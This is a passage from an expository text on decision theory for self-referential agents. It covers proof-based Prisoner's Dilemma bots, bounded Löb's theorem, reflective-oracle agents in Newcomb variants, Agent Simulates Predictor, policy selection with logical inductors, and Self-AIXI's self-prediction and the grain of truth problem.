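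The second test needs a stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its search finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA could prove that no such proof exists only by proving its own consistency, so PrudentBot uses PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against CooperateBot with the example of a cold virus. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, with a small chance of starting an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. One can call this cooperation, but nobody thinks they should repay the virus by infecting their friends. The virus's behaviour does not depend on a prediction of what its host will do, so the host has no reason to reward it.

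### Proofs of limited length

FairBot searches through infinitely many proofs, so no ordinary program can do what it does. DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version that always stops:

```
def DupocBot(k)(other):
    search the proofs of at most k characters for one that shows
        "other cooperates with DupocBot(k)"
    if the search finds one:
        return "cooperate"
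    return "defect"
```

If k is 10, no useful proof is short enough, so DupocBot always defects. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that an audience of some 100 computer scientists spent five minutes discussing what two DupocBots would do when k is large. About 95% predicted that both would search until they reached the limit and then defect.

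The prediction is wrong because Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of limited length. Let □ₖP mean "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let P(k) be a statement about the number k. In outline, the theorem is:

If the system proves that □ₖP(k) → P(k) for all large k, then it proves P(k) for all large k.

Let P(k) be the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)". If P(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so the condition holds. The theorem then gives one general proof that covers all large k. To apply it to a particular k, we only need to add a few lines that mention k, and the number of digits in k grows much more slowly than k. So once k is large enough, the proof fits within the limit, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

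Critch proves that this also works for programs with different texts. Each program must cooperate whenever it finds a proof, within its limit, that the other cooperates. The limit has to increase with the length of the other program's text, since a proof about a long program may have to be long. Two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if one limit is much larger than the other.

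The theorem guarantees that two DupocBots cooperate when their limit is above some threshold, but it doesn't give the threshold's value. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists finding an explicit value as an open problem. Until someone finds one, we cannot say whether two DupocBots with a given limit would cooperate.

A program can also avoid proofs, and any analysis of its opponent's text, by running its opponent. Two programs that always run each other never stop, but Levine describes programs that occasionally act without running the other. For example, a program might cooperate outright with probability 1/100 and otherwise run its opponent and copy the result. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 100 steps on average, and each earlier program in the chain copies the cooperation at the end.

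### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot, the reverse of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof, within its limit, that the other program defects. For large k it defects against its own copy, although it looks more generous than DupocBot. The argument is the same as before, with "defects" in place of "cooperates". A short proof that CupodBot defects against itself would make it defect, so such a proof exists.

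Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot and CupodBot meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This does not follow from the symmetry between the programs, because both use the same proof checker, and exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in their code does not exchange them inside the checker. If the programs were perfect mirror images, they would have to take opposite actions, and DupocBot would have to be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector.

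Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, make the argument work by choosing a suitable formal system. They add two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the symbols throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two bots' proof searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, but the system's soundness rules this out. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0, for every k.

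This settles the conjecture for their system, though not for every system that Critch and colleagues had in mind. Duclaux and colleagues also checked their results, including the limited version of Löb's theorem for their system, with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, but Lean checks every step, so this does not make the theorems less reliable.

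One of the verified results concerns DIMCID, a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, the other program defects". For large k, it defects against every program, which corrects a claim by Critch and colleagues that it cooperates with CooperateBot. If DIMCID has a short proof that it will defect, it can also prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects", because the first half is false, and so it defects. By Löb's theorem, a proof that it will defect therefore exists. This is the same kind of spurious proof as in the five-and-ten problem, and it prevents DIMCID from recognising even a program that always cooperates.

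The outcomes of some matches are still unknown. One example is DupocBot's match against a program that cooperates with everyone unless it proves that its opponent's source code is identical to CupodBot's. This program cooperates with DupocBot, but only because its search for that proof fails. To recognise this, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k characters that another search of up to k characters finds nothing. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates with it.

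### Knowing only part of the other program

All these programs have the other's complete text. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive a belief instead, in the form of a probability for each program the opponent might be. They adapt DupocBot to this setting as follows:

```
def TauDupocBot(k, threshold)(belief):
    total = 0
    for each program p in belief:
        if a proof of at most k characters shows that p would
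                cooperate if it were certain of facing TauDupocBot:
            total = total + belief[p]
    if total >= threshold:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and TauDupocBot assigns probability 0.9 to facing a copy of itself and 0.1 to facing DefectBot. For large k, it finds the proof that its copy cooperates. The total is therefore 0.9, above the threshold, so it cooperates. If the opponent is DefectBot, TauDupocBot gets 0. So it is exploitable even though everything it proves is true, because its proofs may be about a program other than its opponent.

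Duclaux and colleagues give a condition under which a program's knowledge of its opponent is useless for achieving cooperation. Suppose each player could always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. Then, if neither player randomises, the only outcomes of program equilibria are the original game's Nash equilibria without randomising. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect.

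The condition is about behaviour, so how much of another program's text an agent can read may matter little. If an opponent could read all of a program except its last line, and that line could override the rest, the opponent would learn nothing about what the program will do. Testing is limited in a similar way, because a program can cooperate on the test inputs its opponent sees and defect on all others.

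### What counts as a copy for an agent that uses proofs?

FairBot checks only what the other player does. The halting-oracle agent that Slepnev designed with Nesov checks what the whole world program returns for each action the agent could take, so it needs no separate test for copies. In effect, it treats any part of the world that PA proves equivalent to it as itself. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs B(), a translation of A() into another language. If PA proves that A() and B() return the same action, it also proves that one-boxing pays 1,000,000 and two-boxing pays 1,000, so the agent one-boxes.

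A program can be equivalent to the agent without PA being able to prove it. The following predictor is an example:

```
def Predictor():
    if halts(contradiction_search):
        return 2
    return A()
```

As in the program R from the first section, the search never stops if PA is sound, so the predictor always returns the same action as the agent. But PA cannot prove this, and so cannot rule out the line that returns 2. Let X be "if the agent one-boxes, it gets 0". PA can reason as follows:

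1. Suppose PA proves X, and suppose the agent one-boxes.
2. If PA is inconsistent, the predictor has returned 2. The opaque box is empty and the agent gets 0, as X states.
3. If PA is consistent, the agent did not one-box because of the chicken rule. That would require a proof that it does not one-box, and PA could use this proof to show that it does.
4. The agent must therefore have compared payoffs. By X, it valued one-boxing at 0. It valued two-boxing at 1,000, because it two-boxes only if PA is consistent, and the predictor then foresees this. So it would have two-boxed, which contradicts line 1.
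5. The only possible case is therefore the one in line 2, and X is true.

This proves □X → X, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X. The agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000, although the predictor would have matched either choice. The reasoning is much like Troll Bridge. The agent fails to recognise a perfect predictor because PA cannot rule out a difference that never appears in practice.

### The masked oracle

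The agent that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano built with a reflective oracle follows CDT and defects against its own copy. It does so despite the oracle's apparent advantage, which is that its answers depend on what programs do and not on how they are written.

Taylor proposed a repair. Recall that the agent chooses by returning O(E, 1/2), where E is a machine that compares the payoffs of its two actions. Newcomb's problem then looks like this, with 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing:

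```
def A():
    return O(E, 1/2)

def U():
    x = O(E, 1/2)      # the agent's choice
    y = O(E, 1/2)      # the prediction
    return 1000*x + 1000000*(1 - y)
```

Under CDT, E changes x and holds y fixed, so two-boxing always looks better by 1,000. In Taylor's version, E runs U() with a masked oracle, which gives the same answers as O to every query except (E, 1/2). E runs U() once with the answer to that query masked to 0 and once with it masked to 1. Since the choice and the prediction use the same query, the mask changes both.

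If the supposed answer is 0, then x and y are both 0 and the payoff is 1,000,000. If it is 1, they are both 1 and the payoff is 1,000. To turn the difference into a probability, E divides it by the largest possible payoff, 1,001,000, and returns 1 with probability

(−999,000 / 1,001,000 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.001.

This is below 1/2, so the real oracle returns 0 and the agent one-boxes. The same method makes it cooperate with an exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

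Now suppose the predictor asks about the agent instead of repeating the agent's query. We replace one line of U():

```
    y = O(A, 1/2)      # the prediction
```

If the agent's action is certain, this prediction is still correct, because the oracle's answer about A matches what A does. But the mask no longer reaches it:

| Prediction | Supposed answer to (E, 1/2) | Choice x | Prediction y | Payoff |
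|---|---|---|---|---|
| O(E, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| O(E, 1/2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| O(A, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | unchanged | 1,000,000(1 − y) |
| O(A, 1/2) | 1 | 1 | unchanged | 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − y) |

In the last two rows, two-boxing is better by 1,000 whatever y is. E returns 1 with probability about 0.5005, so the oracle returns 1 and the agent two-boxes. The predictor's query also returns 1, and the agent gets 1,000.

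The oracle's real answers about E and A are correct. The mask causes the problem, because it picks out one query by its text and changes only that answer. When E supposes that the answer to its query is 0, A would return 0 as well, but the masked oracle still gives the old answer about A. The agent therefore imagines acting differently while predictions of its action stay the same.

This failure can occur even if the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma uses a copy of E with only a comment added. Its query then has a different text, so the mask doesn't cover it and the agent defects. We could mask the query about A as well, but the predictor could then query a third program that calls A. Masking more queries is like adding texts to CliqueBot's list, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for finding every program that behaves the same way.

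Taylor considered requiring the altered oracle to be reflective too, so that the supposed answer would carry over to every query that depends on it. But such an oracle may not exist. If a machine always returns 1, every reflective oracle must answer that the machine's probability of returning 1 is greater than 1/2, so we cannot suppose otherwise. The same problem arises if E correctly favours one-boxing with every reflective oracle. E's probability of returning 1 is then below 1/2 whichever reflective oracle it uses, so every reflective oracle returns 0 for (E, 1/2), and the agent cannot suppose that it two-boxes.

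The chicken rule addresses a similar problem for agents that use proofs by preventing PA from ruling out any action. Taylor suggested that one might design E so that a suitable oracle always exists, but did not find a way to do this and was unsure whether the chicken rule could be adapted to oracles.

### When recognising a copy is costly

In the examples so far, agents have lost money by failing to recognise programs like themselves. Vanessa Kosoy's anti-Newcomb problem, in *Identity and quining in UDT*, has the opposite effect. The predictor fills the boxes as usual, but it always simulates a UDT agent, whoever the player is.

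A UDT player finds its own program in the simulation, reasons as in the ordinary problem, and one-boxes, getting $1,000,000. The simulation one-boxes whatever a CDT player does, so the CDT player takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. A UDT agent that knew it would face this problem would rather replace itself with a program that two-boxes.

Kosoy blames the way the agent identifies itself. The agent uses quining to find its source code and then treats every occurrence of that code as under its control. She proposes that an agent identify itself by its origin instead. Its precursor, which may be a programmer or an earlier version of the agent, chose which program to put in the player's place. The agent should ask what the precursor ought to have chosen. Since the predictor simulates UDT regardless of that choice, the precursor ought to have chosen a program that two-boxes.

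If the agent thinks its precursor might have written a program that reasons just like the simulated one, the two decisions become linked again and the agent may one-box. Kosoy therefore has the agent imagine that the precursor wrote only a lookup table, which lists an action for each input and contains no reasoning that could match the simulated program's.

A reader called Manfred replied that one can construct such a problem for any decision theory, so no theory should have to win on all of them. Kosoy answered that this problem is fairer than, say, one that destroys any computer running a particular algorithm. Once we fix the simulated program, every player's payoff depends only on whether it takes one box or two.

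They also disagreed about what happens when the predictor simulates Kosoy's improved theory. She holds that the improved agent should two-box and accept $1,000, because its precursor could not have done better with any other program. Manfred would one-box to get the $1,000,000. If a theory's followers one-box in the problem built around it, they get $1,000,000, but a player who always two-boxes gets $1,001,000. If they two-box, no other player can beat them, but everyone gets at most $1,000.

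Another reader objected that an agent identifying itself by its origin would no longer cooperate with its copies. Kosoy replied that two agents still cooperate if their precursors' decisions are linked, for example because the precursors are alike. She thinks that without such a link, cooperation may not be rational from the precursor's point of view, even if the two agents have identical code.

Wei Dai raised the further difficulty that an agent with more computing power than its precursor could work out which program the precursor wrote. It would then have to evaluate the precursor's other options while knowing that the precursor did not choose them, just as the agent in the five-and-ten problem had to evaluate an action it had proved it would not take. Kosoy suggested that the agent could evaluate these options using only as much computation as its precursor had, which would not be enough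 to find out what the precursor did.

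## What happens when the agent can predict its own predictor?

In the versions of Newcomb's problem so far, the agent could not work out the prediction before choosing. Vladimir Slepnev's problem Agent Simulates Predictor, which builds on an idea of Gary Drescher's, gives the agent far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor cannot run the agent to the end, but it may still foresee the agent's choice by a short argument, just as a short proof by induction shows what Count returns. With 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, the programs are:

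```
def Predictor():
    search the proofs of at most N characters for one that shows "A() = 1"
    if the search finds one:
        return 1
    return 2

def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if Predictor() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

Suppose A() has enough time to trace the predictor's whole run before it chooses. Then:

1. The agent finds out whether Predictor() returns 1 or 2.
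2. If it returns 1, one-boxing pays 1,000,000 and two-boxing pays 1,001,000.
3. If it returns 2, one-boxing pays 0 and two-boxing pays 1,000.
4. Two-boxing pays 1,000 more in both cases, so the agent returns 2.
5. This argument is short, and it works without knowing what the agent finds in line 1. It shows that A() = 2, so a sound system cannot prove that A() = 1, and Predictor() returns 2.
6. The opaque box is empty, and the agent gets 1,000.

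An agent consisting only of `return 1` would have got 1,000,000, because the predictor would have found the proof immediately.

The problem is consistent, though it may seem contradictory because the prediction depends on the agent's choice while the agent treats the prediction as settled. The prediction is correct, and it is also the output of a program that the agent can run.

### Stronger axioms against a stronger oracle

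Patrick LaVictoire developed an idea of Jessica Taylor's by working out two cases in which one side has stronger axioms and the other has a stronger oracle. The stronger axioms are those of ZFC, the standard set theory, which can prove that PA is sound.

The stronger oracle is a second-level oracle, which determines whether a program that can query a halting oracle ever halts. To compare it with ZFC, we need a corresponding formal system. A Π1 statement has the form "every number n has property P", where a program can check P for any given n. One example is "this program never halts", which means that for every n, the program has not halted within n steps. We can check this for any given n by running the program for n steps. Let PA+Π1 be PA with every true Π1 statement added as an axiom. A program with a halting oracle can recognise these axioms and search for proofs that use them, so a second-level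 oracle can determine whether PA+Π1 proves a given statement.

**Lemma.** Let φ be a statement built from Π1 statements using "and", "or" and "not". Then ZFC proves "φ is true if and only if PA+Π1 proves φ".

*Proof.* ZFC proves that PA+Π1 is sound, so φ is true if PA+Π1 proves it. Conversely, suppose φ is true. Each true Π1 part of φ is an axiom of PA+Π1, and each false part has a counterexample that PA can check. PA+Π1 therefore proves or refutes each part, and from these results it proves φ. ZFC can carry out this whole argument.

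The agent in both cases is modal UDT. It looks for a proof that some action gives the highest payoff, then the next highest, and so on, and acts on the first proof it finds. The predictor fills the opaque box if its own system proves that the agent one-boxes.

| Case | Agent uses | Predictor uses | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, with a halting oracle | PA+Π1, with a second-level oracle | One box | 1,000,000 |
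| Agent simulates predictor | PA+Π1, with a second-level oracle | ZFC, with a halting oracle | Two boxes | 1,000 |

When the predictor has the second-level oracle, the agent's action depends only on what ZFC proves. "ZFC does not prove this statement" is a Π1 statement, so the lemma applies to "A() = 1". ZFC therefore proves that the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent one-boxes, so it also proves that one-boxing pays 1,000,000. If ZFC is sound, the agent then one-boxes, because ZFC cannot prove that either action pays 1,001,000 or that two-boxing pays 1,000,000. The agent would act on any such proof and get a different amount.

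When the agent has the second-level oracle, the prediction depends only on what ZFC proves. By the lemma, PA+Π1 proves whatever the prediction is. ZFC can now reason about the agent as follows:

1. If the box is full, PA+Π1 proves this, and so proves that two-boxing pays 1,001,000. The agent two-boxes.
2. If the box is empty, PA+Π1 proves that two-boxing pays 1,000. It cannot prove that either action pays more, or that one-boxing pays as much, because the agent would act on the proof and PA+Π1 would be unsound. The agent two-boxes again.

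ZFC has proved that the agent two-boxes, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

One could object that two-boxing may be right here because the agent has no reason to trust the predictor. This objection applies most directly to another of LaVictoire's versions, in which the agent searches all PA proofs and the predictor searches ZFC proofs of limited length. PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent cannot rule out that the predictor's proofs are worthless.

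With oracles, the objection needs a small change, because "ZFC is consistent" is a Π1 statement and so, if true, is an axiom of PA+Π1. The agent knows what ZFC predicts it will do, but PA+Π1 still cannot prove that the prediction is correct. If it could, it would prove that the agent two-boxes. It would then also prove "if the agent one-boxes, it gets 1,001,000", because the first half is false, and the agent would one-box, contradicting the proof.

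Even if this excuses the agent, its view of one-boxing is odd. Its system proves that one-boxing pays 0 and does not prove that it pays 1,000,000. The proof relies on the box being empty, not on the agent's refusal to one-box, so it is not spurious in the earlier sense. But the box is empty only because the agent two-boxes.

### The diagonal method

The agent might do better if it did not know the prediction when it chose. Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, suggests that the agent could ensure this by searching for a proof of something it should not know and, if it finds one, acting to make the conclusion false. If the agent's formal system is sound, no such proof can exist. The chicken rule is an example in which the agent should not know its own action.

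An agent without an oracle can use the method with a time-limited proof search. Suppose the correct payoffs in the ordinary Newcomb's problem have proofs of at most L characters. The agent first applies the chicken rule to all proofs up to slightly more than 2L characters. If some action also had a wrong payoff with a proof of at most L characters, joining that proof to the correct one would give a proof short enough to trigger the rule. This cannot happen if the proof system is sound, so no such spurious proof exists. A reader pointed out that lengthening the search changes the agent's code, which could lengthen the proofs. In this example the payoffs follow from the text of U() alone, so L stays the same, but it could change in other problems.

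For Agent Simulates Predictor, Nesov applies the method to the prediction:

```
def A():
    search for M steps for a proof of "Predictor() = 1"
    if the search finds one:
        return 2
    compare the payoffs, and act on the first proofs found
```

Predictor() returns 1 only if it proves that A() = 1. If the agent's search succeeded, A() would return 2, and one of the two programs would have proved something false. So if their systems are sound, the search fails. The agent could still prove "if A() = 1, then Predictor() = 1". That would link the prediction to the agent's choice without settling what the prediction is, and would give the agent a reason to one-box.

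Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply foresee two-boxing. Wei Dai explained that if Predictor() returns 1, a trace of its run proves this, so an agent that searches far enough finds the proof and two-boxes. Nesov replied that M is tiny compared with what the agent could do. The agent finds the conditional proof early and acts on it before it could trace the predictor. The agent's short run may also be simple enough for the predictor to follow.

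The agent would then succeed by leaving most of its computing power unused. This requires a short proof that the agent's choice and the prediction are linked, and Nesov did not show that one exists. He listed proving that both programs one-box as an open problem.

Wei Dai also asked how the agent could tell which parts of the world it should keep unpredictable. Nesov tentatively answered that it should keep all of them unpredictable, as long as it can still predict them given its own action. He thought this might be what it means for an agent to control an event.

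### Choosing a policy first

An agent can also compute the prediction but decide beforehand how to use it. Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, does this with a logical inductor. Let Pₙ be the probabilities that the inductor gives to statements at stage n. The agent works as follows:

1. It runs the inductor to an early stage f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n. For example, f(n) could be log(n).
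2. It uses these early probabilities to choose a policy, which is a program that takes Pₙ and returns an action. It picks the policy with the highest expected payoff given that it adopts that policy.
3. It runs the inductor to stage n and takes the action that the policy returns.

Occasionally it picks a policy at random, so that it can learn how each one performs.

In Demski's version of the problem, the agent can compute Pₙ, while the predictor can only run the inductor to some earlier stage g(n). If f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can work out the agent's policy, but the agent chooses that policy before it can know the prediction. One-boxing policies then have higher expected payoffs, because the predictor responds to the policy.

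The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent can one-box slightly more than 95% of the time. It always gets the million and takes the extra 1,000 in almost 5% of rounds, for an average of nearly 1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to the probability q of one-boxing, the average payoff is

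1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q),

which is highest when the agent always one-boxes.

Choosing f is difficult. If f(n) is too large, the agent already knows the prediction when it chooses its policy, and the original problem returns. If it is too small, the early probabilities are too crude for comparing policies sensibly. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance about this choice. Richard Ngo suggested adding an even earlier stage that decides how to use the early one. Martín Soto, another reader, replied that this only moves the trade-off, because no general rule can determine which information an agent should ignore unless somebody already knows which information is harmful.

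A variant with a flower-planting agent shows how easily the agent can learn too much. Its creator runs it only if the creator can predict that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. If it chooses a policy before it knows that it exists, it chooses to plant. If its axioms already imply that it exists, it sees no reason to plant, and the creator never runs it.

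Demski also thinks policy selection fails on Troll Bridge, although he had not checked the proof in detail. A slowly growing f only delays the failure, because the early stage eventually becomes powerful enough to find the argument against crossing. Paul Christiano doubted this and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the inductor's initial money bet on crossing. Demski answered that if the inductor immediately accepts whatever has a proof, this trader would lose its money as soon as the argument appeared.

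### Is the problem fair?

Chris Leong raises the possibility in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* that an agent should not be expected to do well in Agent Simulates Predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory can succeed on every problem, since a problem could punish everyone who does not choose the alphabetically first option. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. In Agent Simulates Predictor, how the agent decides also matters. A program that one-boxes immediately gets the million, while one that one-boxes after a calculation too complicated for the predictor gets nothing.

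One reader agreed, and said the problem falls outside the three classes of fair problem he had defined for UDT. Another proposed a repeated version in which the predictor is a logical inductor that learns from earlier rounds. The predictor eventually learns any regular policy, whatever the agent's source code, so only the policy affects the payoffs. This makes the problem fair in Leong's sense but does not solve it, because an agent that computes the prediction for a round still finds that two-boxing pays 1,000 more in that round.

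In the discussion of Leong's question, a third reader thinks a problem is fair if it captures something about the real world, and gives a bargaining game as an example. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. The human knows that the agent can simulate people perfectly, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because anything higher would get it nothing. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though only the agent can predict the other player.

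Leong answered that this is a normal part of dealing with other agents, and suspected that a theory which did well on such problems would do badly on others. The reader replied that an agent could first work out what kind of problem it faces and then use whichever theory suits it. That would help in Agent Simulates Predictor only if the predictor could follow this reasoning too. Even if the problem is unfair, an agent that faces it still needs a way to decide what to do.

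### When both query the same oracle

A reflective oracle removes the difference in computing power, because the agent and the predictor can each use it to learn how likely the other is to return either answer. With 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, the problem becomes:

```
def Predictor():
    return O(A, 1/2)

def U():
    x = A()
    y = Predictor()
    return 1000*x + 1000000*(1 - y)
```

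If the agent looks up the prediction and takes whichever action pays more given that prediction, it two-boxes and gets 1,000. The result is the same as before, even though the agent no longer has more computing power than the predictor. It misses out on the million because it can learn the prediction and treats it as fixed when choosing.

Suppose the agent uses the diagonal method here, asking the oracle about the predictor and doing the opposite by returning 1 − O(Predictor, 1/2). As with the liar machine, the oracle has to randomise, and the agent and the predictor each return 1 half the time. Because the oracle's answers are independent, the prediction is right only half the time, and the agent gets 500,500 on average. This is much more than 1,000, but about half what an agent that always one-boxes would get.

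Evidential decision theory (EDT) values each action by the expected payoff given that the agent takes it. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* uses a modified reflective oracle to build an EDT agent for the five-and-ten problem. The construction relies on the agent's estimate of the payoff for taking the 10 being exact whenever the agent assigns that action any positive probability.

With an ordinary reflective oracle, exact estimates of this kind would not make the agent one-box. Suppose it two-boxes 99% of the time. The oracle then always predicts two-boxing, so the agent gets nothing when it one-boxes. If it instead one-boxes 99% of the time, the box is always full, so it gets 1,001,000 when it two-boxes. Two-boxing looks better by 1,000 in both cases, because the prediction depends on the agent's probability of two-boxing, not on what it does this time.

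The comparison changes if the agent evaluates whole policies. Let q be the probability that it two-boxes:

- If q is below 1/2, the box is full and the average payoff is 1,000,000 + 1,000q.
- If q is above 1/2, the box is empty and the average payoff is 1,000q.

Always one-boxing pays 1,000,000, and two-boxing slightly less than half the time pays almost 1,000,500. To make this comparison, the agent needs a version of U() where changing its policy also changes the program the predictor asks about. The agent built by Fallenstein and colleagues uses a version that changes only its own action. The oracle gives correct answers about both versions, so its answers don't determine which one the agent should use.

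Demski doubts that there is a single correct picture of how the world depends on an agent. He thinks the agent gets a different picture at each level of processing power, and that some of these pictures are more useful than others. A logical inductor passes through these levels as it runs, so an agent that uses one can choose its policy at an early level. A reflective oracle has no early stage at which the prediction is still unknown, so the agent's decision theory has to specify what to hold fixed even when the agent could look it up.

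## Can an agent learn its own policy by watching itself act?

An agent could also learn its own behaviour from experience, without reading its code or asking an oracle about its next action. People do this when they set a second alarm because they know they sleep through the first.

An agent that learns its policy by watching itself act starts with a class of policies it might be following and a prior probability, or weight, for each. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history of actions and observations. Whenever the agent acts, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so policies that made the action likely gain weight and the others lose it. The agent learns how it behaves (semantic self-knowledge) but not how its program is written, because two programs that always act alike leave the same record.

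### From AIXI to Self-AIXI

Agents of this kind developed from AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a theoretical ideal for acting in an unknown environment. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every environment that a program can describe, gives simpler ones more prior weight, and updates the weights based on what it observes. To choose an action, it works through all possible continuations and takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected reward, counting later rewards for less. AIXI doesn't learn about its own behaviour from observation, because it assumes its later choices will be optimal and calculates what they would be.

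Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace most of this planning with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has the same kind of beliefs about its environment, but it also has a self-model, which is the weighted average of the policies it might be following. It chooses like this:

```
def SelfAIXI(history):
    for a in actions:
        value[a] = expected reward from taking a now
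                   and then acting as the self-model predicts
    return the action with the highest value
```

The agent optimises only its current action. It treats its later actions as something to predict, much as it predicts the weather.

For example, suppose the agent plays rounds of two steps, knows the rewards, and cares only about the current round. At the first step it chooses "short", which gives a reward of 6 immediately, or "long", which gives nothing yet. At the second step it chooses between rewards of 1 and 0 if it chose "short", or between 10 and 0 if it chose "long". The best plan is to choose "long" and then take the 10.

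The agent thinks it might be following one of two policies, Careful or Random. Both choose at random at the first step. At the second, Careful takes the larger payment and Random picks each payment with probability 1/2. The agent gives Careful a prior weight of 0.25, so it expects to take the larger payment with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. "Short" is worth 6 + 0.625 = 6.625 and "long" is worth 10 × 0.625 = 6.25, so the agent chooses "short".

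At the second step, nothing remains to predict, and the agent takes the 1. Careful was certain to do this and Random had an even chance, so the weight of Careful rises to 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.4. This changes the agent's choice in the next round:

| Round | Weight of Careful | Chance of taking the larger payment | Value of "short" | Value of "long" | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 6.625 | 6.25 | 7 |
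| 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 6.70 | 7.00 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 6.79 | 7.86 | 10 |

An optimal planner would have chosen "long" in the first round. Self-AIXI starts choosing it only after observing enough of its own behaviour to expect that it will carry out the second step correctly.

### When does Self-AIXI do as well as AIXI?

Catt and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, the reward Self-AIXI can expect approaches what AIXI could expect in the same position. In outline, the argument is:

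1. If the self-model includes the agent's true policy, its predictions converge to what the agent actually does.
2. Self-AIXI takes the action that looks best given those predictions. Once the self-model predicts these choices correctly, changing a single action no longer looks like an improvement.
3. A policy that no single change can improve is close to optimal, provided the agent isn't badly wrong about what would follow the actions it does not take.

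Line 1 assumes that the true policy is in the class and has a positive prior weight, which can be small. By a standard result about Bayesian prediction, if the true policy has weight w, the self-model's expected total error is at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the agent runs. For a weight of 1/1000, this limit is about ten bits, where one bit is the error from giving probability 1/2 to something certain to happen.

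Line 3 needs an assumption that Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the reward that the agent would miss by following its self-model must not be much greater after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this holds except in exotic cases. In their small experiment with practical approximations of both agents, the Self-AIXI version did better than the AIXI version in three environments and equally well in two.

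### The grain of truth problem

It is hard to ensure that the class contains the agent's true policy, because that policy depends on the class. Self-AIXI consults its self-model, which averages over the class, so changing the class can change what the agent does. If we add the missing policy, we also change the self-model, and the agent may then follow another policy outside the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a similar loop, in which two players keep adding each other's latest policy to their lists.

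The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the problem in 1993 for players who learn about one another. They showed that such players learn to predict each other if each assigns at least a small probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use.

Some small classes have this property. One example, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If a player is nearly sure that the other will start defecting in round 10, its best reply is to start in round 9, which is another strategy in the class. But a player limited to this class couldn't learn about an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting.

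A natural larger class is the set of all policies that ordinary programs can compute. Suppose an ordinary program could also compute the self-model for this class. With two actions, 0 and 1, we could then write:

```
def Contrarian(history):
    if self_model(history) > 1/2:     # predicted chance of action 1
        return 0
    return 1
```

Contrarian never takes an action to which the self-model gives a probability above 1/2, so the self-model gives its first n actions a combined probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. But Contrarian is an ordinary program, so it is in the class and has some weight w, and the self-model must give those actions a combined probability of at least w. If w is 1/1000, these two bounds contradict each other after ten steps, because 1/2¹⁰ is 1/1024, which is less than w.

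So no ordinary program can compute the self-model. Self-AIXI uses the self-model to choose its actions, so we have no reason to expect an ordinary program to compute its policy either. AIXI has the same problem with other agents, because it does not consider environments that contain another AIXI.

### How a reflective oracle supplies the grain of truth

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, constructs a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's policy. The class consists of every policy that a program can compute with access to a particular reflective oracle.

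The oracle first makes it possible to list every policy in the class. Some programs never return an action, but the oracle assigns any missing probability to one of the actions. Every program therefore defines a complete policy, so a list of all programs is also a list of these policies.

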